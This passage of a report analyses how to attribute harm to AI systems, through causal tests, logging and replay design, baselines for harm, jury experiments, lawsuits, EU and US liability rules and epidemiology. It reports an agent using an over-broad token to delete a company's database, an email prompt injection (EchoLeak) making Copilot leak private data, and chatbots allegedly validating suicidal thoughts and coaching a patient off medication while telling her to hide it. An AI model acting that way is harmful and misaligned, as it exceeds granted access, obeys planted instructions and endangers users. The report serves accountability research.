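Halpern (2014) also describes a way to grade causes, which he developed with Hana Chockler. The "degree of responsibility" is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on this one event. In the 11–0 vote, five other votes must switch to make it 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When all ten agents act, eight must stop before the crash depends on any one of the others, so each agent's degree is 1/9. Despite its name, this number measures causal importance and does not determine who must answer for the harm. It is also unsuitable for dividing compensation, because the ten agents' degrees add up to 10/9.

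Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn that someone could exploit redundancy deliberately, by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents until none of them passes the but-for test. They call this attribution laundering. HANSARD is their proposed design for recording what groups of agents do and investigating it afterwards. It would report redundancy as a "synergy residual":

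synergy residual = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each agent alone) ÷ effect of removing all agents

An effect here is the fall in the probability of harm when agents are removed. In both cases above, removing all ten agents prevents the crash (an effect of 1), and removing any single agent has no effect (0). The residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value, which means the combination produced the harm. If each agent had instead been a necessary step in a chain, removing any one would have prevented the crash, and the residual would be (1 − 10)/1 = −9.

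The residual is the same whether ten agents acted or two acted with eight substitutes standing by. To separate these cases, HANSARD would report how many agents investigators had to hold inactive before removing one agent made a difference. In the standby case this number is eight. If all ten acted, removing a single agent never makes a difference, whichever facts are held fixed, and a search that tests agents one by one finds no cause. Only the residual would then show that the group caused the crash.

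The design also divides the total effect among the agents with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible subgroup. In this example every agent gets one tenth, including the eight that did nothing in the standby case. That seems wrong as a measure of what each agent did, which is a good reason to list the causes separately, as HANSARD would.

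Engineers often build in spare agents for reliability, so a high residual is not evidence of bad intent. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say they have not calibrated the measure or studied how it behaves in systems that are partly redundant and partly sequential. HANSARD is still a design, not a working system.

### What a replay can prove

All these tests depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. With software, though, investigators can sometimes rerun the events without the suspected agent. HANSARD would record the model version, its settings, the random seed and every response from outside tools for this purpose. The replay would use the recorded responses instead of calling the tools again, so it would not, for example, send a second real payment.

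Because a model's outputs vary, investigators usually have to repeat the replay many times and compare rates. In a hypothetical example, the harm occurs in 95 of 100 replays with the agent and in 65 of 100 without it. The agent raises the probability of harm by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 40 points. If the investigators had announced beforehand that the lower end of the interval must be at least 10 points, this result would pass. With the same rates but only 20 replays of each kind, the interval would run from about 7 to 53 points, and the result would fail.

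Even the larger experiment does not establish that the agent was necessary for the harm in the real incident. The harm occurred in 65% of replays without the agent, so it would probably have happened anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) explains that determining what would have happened in a particular case requires a model of how the action produces the outcome, as well as outcome statistics.

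Replays are also limited because, once investigators remove an agent, the remaining agents may take new actions for which the recording contains no response. If the search finds no cause, this means only that none turned up among the combinations tested, and Sardianos and colleagues insist that it never exonerates anyone. If the model version that acted is no longer available, they recommend making no causal claim. They call the question of when a replay is valid the largest gap in their proposal.

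They would also limit what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence. A complete, tamper-evident record is enough to describe what happened. A causal claim also requires replays, and naming the person or organisation behind an agent further requires independent records from separate organisations. They expect most real investigations to have only the complete record. By this standard, many confident public accounts of AI incidents would count only as descriptions.

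### Finding the chain of causes

Investigators need candidate causes before they can test any. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for finding them, based on methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries. In this framework, choices made during development and conditions at the time of the incident lead to an error in how the agent handles its task, and that error leads to the harm.

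| Part of the chain | What it covers | PocketOS as an illustration | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, standing instructions, and the code around the model | No safeguard stopped a destructive command | System prompts, change logs, and logs from the surrounding code |
| Context | The task, the tools and the information available | A token for the whole account sat in an unrelated file | User prompts, web pages or files the agent read, and tool permissions and errors |
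| The agent's reasoning | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent used the token to delete a volume | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions |

Ezell and colleagues call the last group cognitive errors, by which they mean observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. The categories can overlap, and they provide only hypotheses about the cause. Investigators could test a hypothesis by changing the suspected factor and running the task again, for example by giving the agent a token with narrower permissions.

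In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. The public information does not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These errors might need different remedies, and outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's patch addressed the error that occurred without the logs and reasoning traces.

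Reasoning traces are the most contested of these records. Ezell and colleagues consider them useful for all three parts of the chain, even though they can be inaccurate. Sardianos and colleagues would exclude an agent's account of itself from the causal analysis. Under their rule, investigators would treat the PocketOS agent's "confession" as something to explain rather than as testimony. This seems right for deciding what caused a harm, although investigators can still use a trace to decide what to test.

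Records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. The false murder tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days, so a 30-day limit would have been too short in that case. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents handle money or have access to users' accounts. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short compared with how long intrusions can go undetected and how long lawsuits last.

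### Harm compared with what?

An action can cause an outcome without causing harm, because harm also involves a comparison. Richens and colleagues define harm as how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so compared with no treatment, it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

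Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it actually causes an outcome that is below the default level and worse than the outcome they contrast it with. They call the harm "strict" if, in addition, the alternative action would not have left the person worse off.

The definition can be applied to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, Bob would have suffered worse injuries, and the harm was not strict. But Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If an alert counts as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict. The definition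 does not settle either of these two points, which are what the two sides disagree about.

The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default action is to follow medical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare allergic reaction has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that no treatment is the better default for that question. They also describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. The soldier dies either way, because one enemy sniper will shoot him if the officer tries and another will shoot him if the officer does not. Yet if an analyst holds fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the analyst must conclude that the officer harmed the soldier. The same step correctly identified Suzy as a cause, but its odd result here is a serious objection to applying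 it mechanically.

Both groups accept that no single baseline suits every case. Suppose someone with chest pain asks an AI model for advice at night. The model advises waiting until morning, and the person suffers lasting heart damage. The probabilities in this table are invented, and avoiding the damage has a value of 1, so each probability is also the amount of harm under the definition Richens and colleagues use.

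| Baseline | Chance of avoiding the damage | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | What this person would have done alone |
| A human adviser | 90% | What nurses advise on the same facts |
| A safer model | 60% | How that model answers the same message |

The provider would probably prefer the first baseline and the patient's family the second. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with the probable outcome of a human diagnosis. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

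Almost any system can look harmful when compared with a safer model, although investigators can test that baseline directly. Richens and colleagues show the same problem with medical treatments. Compared with the best possible choice for each patient, even the mild treatment is harmful, because some of the patients who died would have lived with the dangerous one. It is more natural to say that the mild treatment failed to help them. A safer model is therefore a fair baseline only if the provider should have been using it, for example because an available update had fixed a known defect. Deciding this partly requires a judgement about what the provider owed its users, which causal analysis cannot supply. The choice of baseline hardly matters in the PocketOS case, since the database would almost certainly have been left alone if the company had used a human engineer, a safer model or no agent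 at all.

### How people assign causes

Juries, journalists and the public rarely use formal definitions of causation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Everyone read a fictional story in which hacked bank accounts led to large losses. Who ordered the hacking and who carried it out differed between versions of the story. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and whether it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

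The first experiment had 50 participants, and the next two had about 160 each, split between different versions of the story. The effect size in the table is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment and story | Person's causal rating | AI's causal rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
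| 1. User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42 | 80 | 0.78 |
| 2. User orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| 2. User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 2. AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| 3. AI orders the hacking, person does it | 83 | 57 | 0.67 |
| 3. AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 92 | 25 | About 1.8 |

The last effect size is calculated from the reported test statistic because the printed value of −0.28 is inconsistent with that statistic. Participants generally gave the higher rating to whoever chose to hack. When one side ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher whether the human gave the order or followed it.

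When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause and 39 points higher for blame, even though they thought the losses were about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI (22). These ratings therefore did not simply follow the but-for test.

The fourth experiment, with 159 participants in the analysis, added the AI's developer. In one story, the developer found that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer skipped the safety tests. Participants rated the developer as about as much a cause of the harm as the user who ordered the hacking and the AI that chose it. Compared with the second experiment, adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's.

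In the fifth experiment, 160 participants read about an AI made up of a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans. When the AI chose to hack, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, although the user did exactly the same thing in both stories. Participants also rated the losses as somewhat less likely to happen without the user (31, compared with 41 in the second experiment). Under the but-for test, that should have made the user more of a cause. However, the two groups were recruited separately and had average ages of about 45 and 38, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

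Intuitive judgements probably differ from the formal tests because people also consider intention, autonomy and broken rules. In the first experiment, 26% of written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% broken rules. Halpern (2014) treats part of this as a separate matter of blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. A doctor whose drug kills a patient caused the death, but may not deserve blame if nobody could have predicted the reaction. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated cause and blame separately, but the two ratings still mostly rose and fell together. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements.

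Carro and Lagnado argue that these intuitions matter in practice because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. But their results come from variations on a single bank-hacking story, which stated exactly what each party had done. In a real case, the parties would usually dispute those facts, and people's sympathies might affect which version they believed.

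## How do courts and regulators decide who answers for it?

A court has to decide a case even when the causal evidence is incomplete. In an American civil case, the person suing usually has to prove each part of the claim to be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. These standards turn an uncertain causal question into a yes or a no, and the outcome alone doesn't show how close the decision was.

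### From cause to liability

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that a defect in the product's design or warnings caused the harm. Lawyers divide causation into factual and legal cause.

To establish factual cause, courts usually apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. California judges ask juries whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one, though it need not be the only cause. Legal cause then limits how far liability extends. A company is generally liable only for the kinds of harm it could reasonably have foreseen. If another person's deliberate act comes between the company's conduct and the harm, a court may decide that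 the act breaks the chain of causation, though this is less likely if the company should have guarded against that very act.

Suicide is a difficult case of an intervening act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person could have controlled the impulse, but not if the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not. A court applying this rule to a chatbot case would have to judge the user's state of mind, and the chat logs would be important evidence.

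One set of conversations can also raise two causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, so the intervening act was a killing in her death and a suicide in his. The two estates sued OpenAI separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge let both cases continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that what caused the mother's death "is not necessarily coextensive" with what caused the son's.

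The standard of proof also makes a verdict harder to interpret as a probability. Suppose jurors think there is a 70% chance that a chatbot was defective and a 70% chance that, if it was, the defect caused the death. Each is more likely than not, so the claimant wins. But the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

Most decisions in AI cases so far have come well before a verdict. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case therefore hasn't found that the AI system caused the alleged harm.

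### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleges that his emotionally intimate relationship with the chatbot played a part in his death, according to Business Standard. The company argued that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive the chatbot's output. The court let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

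In May 2025, the court allowed claims about defective design and missing warnings to proceed. National Law Review reports that the court determined that the chatbot was a product for these claims, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the question remained open. Both accounts can be true if the court treated the chatbot as a product only to let the design claims continue. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the court never decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

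The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and failed to disengage as the conversations turned towards self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it blamed misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms and said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The case involves both kinds of cause, since OpenAI disputes that the conversations changed the outcome and also points to Adam's own acts.

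A San Francisco court is now handling Raine together with a group of other cases. Grouping them does not indicate whether the claims are sound. The group had 12 cases in February 2026 and 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

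The cases do not all rest on the same legal theory. The motion to coordinate them discussed eight cases, five of them for wrongful death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of these five, all but Raine, allege that OpenAI violated a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Proving such a violation can replace proving carelessness, but the family would still have to show that the violation caused the death.

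### Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, a date confirmed by Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* sets out the complaint's causal path step by step:

- ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, designed a schedule that reduced her seizure medication to nothing over about 25 days.
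- It encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it.
- She took her last dose on or about 10 February and died two days later.
- The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the complaint puts the level of medication in her body at a fifth of the therapeutic minimum.

The last step gives this case physical evidence that the suicide cases lack. If the measurement is right, it supports the claim that she had stopped taking an effective dose. It doesn't establish that she would have kept taking the drug without ChatGPT, or that she would have survived if she had. Her neurologist told *The New York Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. That helps compare ChatGPT with a human adviser, but it doesn't show what she would have done alone.

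OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after she died. In its statement, OpenAI addressed the risk from current models and didn't contest the causal path. When IBTimes UK reported the case, OpenAI had not yet answered in court, and the suit was being added to the San Francisco group.

### Tumbler Ridge

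On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She shot two members of her family at home and six people at the local secondary school, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) also counts eight victims and the suspect. Some reports give ten deaths, the first police figure, which included the shooter and, as CTV News explains, a victim who had survived. Straight Arrow News' *AI chatbots are too agreeable. Authorities say it’s creating deadly outcomes* repeated that figure months later and reported nearly two dozen people injured. Even if all their injuries were serious, the attack would not meet this report's definition of a large incident.

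The lawsuits describe two causal paths. The first is a failure to warn. According to the complaints quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack, an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and company leaders refused. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025, and the shooter opened another. The second path is that ChatGPT reinforced her violent ideas in their conversations, which British Columbia alleges in its suit, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. The province and the school district want the costs of the emergency response and a new school.

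The failure to warn is better documented, but whether it contributed to the deaths depends on what the police would have done with a warning. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they already knew of the shooter from earlier mental health calls. According to the police update, officers had never before seized the main gun they believe she used at the school, and its origin was unknown. A police visit in 2025 might have led to treatment or a search, or it might have changed nothing. The failure to warn also concerns a decision by people at OpenAI, not an action of the AI system. A court could hold the company responsible for that decision without finding that ChatGPT itself contributed to the deaths, so an analyst recording harm caused by AI systems should record those findings separately.

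OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for telling the police, which Tom's Hardware gives as a "credible and imminent" threat. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting them, which acknowledges the decision but doesn't concede that a call would have prevented the attack. In November, the company asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a product. It also said that from November 2025 the shooter's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

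One of the claimants relied on the duty that California places on psychotherapists when a patient makes a credible threat. In response, OpenAI told the court that this standard should not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

None of the suits has settled. British Columbia's premier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI wants the cases tried in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The judge is due to hear that request on 17 December 2026, along with a request from the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* to open the records. OpenAI wants to keep the full chat history sealed. The province and the school district say this would hide more than 4,000 pages, which outsiders would need to assess the second causal path.

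OpenAI makes a broader argument about intervening acts in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants have since amended their suits, and OpenAI has again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

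A court could dismiss these cases without deciding what caused the deaths if it finds that OpenAI owed no duty of care or that ChatGPT is not a product. Such a dismissal would not be evidence that the system was harmless.

### How a jury divided fault for a Tesla crash

A full trial can divide fault between a manufacturer and a driver, as happened in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver.

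| Part of the award | Amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the harm | $129 million | $42.6 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the percentage and the award may not be final.

The 33% reflects how far Tesla fell short of what it should have done, and how much that contributed to the crash, compared with the driver. It isn't the probability that Autopilot caused the crash, because the jury had to accept causation before it could divide the fault. It also doesn't mean that a third of a death would have been avoided without the defect. If the driver's inattention and the defect were both necessary, each is a cause of the whole crash under the but-for test. An analyst counting deaths in which the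 system played a part should therefore count one death. The percentage is useful for estimating what Tesla will pay, but it did not apply to the punitive damages, which made up most of the bill.

No comparable verdict exists for a chatbot death. The closest precedent may be a California trial over social media, in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge upheld the verdict in June 2026, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the platform's content. Jurors can evidently trace psychological harm to software design. But Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling. Design and content are also harder to separate in a chatbot, because it writes its own content.

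### Europe's presumptions of defect and cause

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes product liability claims easier to prove and treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 tells courts to presume some of these in certain conditions. They must presume a defect in any of these cases:

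- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. For technically complex products, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after the company has disclosed its evidence need only show that the disputed element is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

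The disclosure rule matters most for AI because the provider usually holds the logs. In an American case, a family may lose if it can't prove its claim from the records. Under the directive, a company weakens its own case if it withholds records it was ordered to produce.

The directive also does not reduce a company's liability to the victim when a third party contributed to the damage, although it may do so if the victim was at fault. If the Tesla crash had come under these rules, the driver's 67% share of responsibility would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims. Tesla could only have tried to recover money from the driver under national law.

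Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database. For harms that do qualify, courts could begin to make more findings against AI systems from 2027 even if the systems become no more dangerous. Anyone comparing European findings before and after that date will need to allow for the change in the rules.

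### What companies must report

Reporting duties require a company to tell an authority about certain events, usually before any court has considered them. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to specified harms. A provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. California's SB 53 uses stronger causal words, defining "critical safety incidents" to include a loss of control "causing" death or bodily injury, and harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

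| Law | Examples of reportable harm | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
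| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours |

The same death could appear in one official record and not in another. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a suicide that a chatbot indirectly led to might qualify. In California, the same event probably wouldn't qualify, because a model that gives harmful replies in an ordinary conversation has arguably not escaped control.

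A report under any of these laws is the company's own judgement, often made early. As with the incident databases, the totals will partly depend on how readily people report.

Regulators can also act without tracing harm to individual victims. On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated and similar in many respects to earlier claims against Meta. Attorneys general often rely on consumer-protection laws, under which a state can usually win penalties by proving that a company misled the public. Such a win would establish misconduct but would not add to the harm attributed to AI systems.

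### Who accepts responsibility, and what follows

Lawsuits follow only a minority of recorded incidents. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents that volunteers recorded before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies. They developed categories of response from a sample of 200 incidents, then used a language model to look for each category in all 1,060.

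| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Start of legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or similar penalty | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

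The public statements included denials and justifications as well as apologies, so the first row doesn't mean that half of the companies accepted responsibility. The paper also reports "attribution" in 47% of incidents, but this means that someone began an investigation or legal action, which is much weaker than causal attribution as defined here. Regulators and other government bodies imposed the penalties in 101 of the 114 cases that had them, while companies provided the compensation in 53 of the 65 cases where it was given.

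The language model agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. That is enough to show that statements are far more common than payments, but the errors could noticeably change a figure as small as 6%. The incidents come mainly from news reports, which often miss private settlements and outcomes years later, so the true compensation rate is probably higher than the table suggests.

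Knowing who built and ran a system doesn't ensure that anyone accepts responsibility for it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from a developer or from the organisation using the system. On a closer reading, only five were official and proactive responses. (The paper also gives the total as 64, but its statement that 97% failed the definition fits only 163.)

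In almost 45% of all incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, which makes that organisation easy to identify. These cases made up only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, were 9% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Most of those responses came from victims, schools or legislators, who reacted because nobody could be held to account. With 48 incidents and incomplete tagging, these percentages are only suggestive. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when the victim is an organisation. For example, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation, but responded to its offensive chatbot Tay with only a blog post.

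### What a settlement leaves out

A company may pay compensation for many reasons, including legal costs, bad publicity and a wish to keep its records private, so payment is not necessarily an admission, although it looks more like one than other responses do. The amount also provides little evidence about causation. In an invented example, one company has a 10% chance of losing $100 million at trial and another has an 80% chance of losing $12.5 million. Each faces an expected loss of $10 million, so, leaving legal costs aside, both might reasonably settle for the same sum, although the evidence against the second is far stronger.

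Settlements also affect which cases reach a verdict. If companies settle only the claims they expect to lose, published judgments will make AI systems look less harmful than they are.

The parties in Garcia settled on unpublished terms, with no finding on whether the chatbot caused Sewell Setzer's death. The settlement therefore gives a risk modeller no grounds for either counting the death as caused by the chatbot or leaving it out. Any probability the modeller assigns to the allegation has to come from the chat records and the medical evidence.

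## Can harm be attributed when no single case can be proved?

A risk modeller who can't tell whether a chatbot caused a particular death can still try to find out whether deaths are more common among chatbot users than they would be without chatbots. Epidemiologists face the same problem with smoking. They know it causes lung cancer, but they usually can't tell whether a given smoker's lung cancer would have developed anyway.

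### From relative risk to a probability

From the relative risk (RR), the ratio of the rates of harm with and without the system, epidemiologists calculate the attributable fraction, which is the share of harm among users that exceeds the base rate:

attributable fraction = 1 − 1/RR

Suppose 12 in every 100,000 users of a system suffer some harm in a year, compared with 8 in every 100,000 non-users. (These numbers are invented.) The RR is 12/8 = 1.5 and the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. Four of the 12 cases are above the base rate, but the figures don't show which four.

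If two assumptions hold, each of the 12 people has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the system. Pearl calls this chance the probability of necessity. It is the probability that someone who used the system and suffered the harm would not have suffered it without the system, which is the but-for test expressed as a probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that the attributable fraction equals this probability under the two assumptions.

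One assumption is no confounding, meaning that users and non-users would have had the same rate of harm if nobody had used the system. Suppose the users in the example were already more troubled than the non-users, and 11 of the 12 would have come to harm anyway. The probability of necessity is then 1/12, or about 8%, though the attributable fraction is still 33%.

The other assumption is that the system never prevents the harm. In a group where 90 people would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, the chatbot might prevent 30 of these deaths and cause 30 others, so 90 people would still die. The RR would be 1 and the attributable fraction zero, even though the chatbot caused a third of the deaths.

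If there is no confounding but the system may prevent some harm, the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on the probability of necessity. For a rare harm the upper bound is 100%, so with an RR of 1.5 the probability could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Chatbots could realistically prevent some harm. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a meta-analysis of 18 studies (3,477 participants) in which treatment chatbots modestly reduced symptoms of depression (a standardised effect of −0.26). But a treatment chatbot is a different product from a general one, and fewer symptoms do not necessarily mean fewer suicides.

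### Why courts look for a doubled risk

The attributable fraction exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2, so lawyers often interpret "more likely than not" as requiring that the risk has at least doubled.

| Relative risk | Extra cases for every 100 expected | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 400 | 80% |

Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of the legal standard, because the attributable fraction is a lower bound. If there is no confounding, an RR above 2 shows that the system was more likely than not a cause, but an RR below 2 doesn't show that it probably wasn't. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smokers with lung cancer, makes the same point and adds that a court must weigh the statistics alongside the other evidence about the individual.

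Some compensation schemes use such probabilities directly. South Korea has calculated them for workers' radiation-related cancer claims since 2005 (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*).

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins also objected that the attributable fraction counts extra cases, so it misses those that would have happened anyway but that the exposure brought on sooner. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that courts also treat something as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner. The paper calls it a "common fallacy" to confuse the attributable fraction with the probability of causation in this sense.

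*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example of two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies, and their twin dies later but before the study ends. Both people in the other pair survive. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure brought forward the death in the exposed group. Similarly, if a chatbot led someone to die by suicide in March, and that person would otherwise have done so in November of the same year, the annual figures would include no extra death.

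Greenland and Robins's argument means that even a perfect estimate of RR doesn't determine the probability of causation in one case. That probability also depends on how the harm develops in individuals, which population figures don't show.

### The base rate among 1.2 billion users

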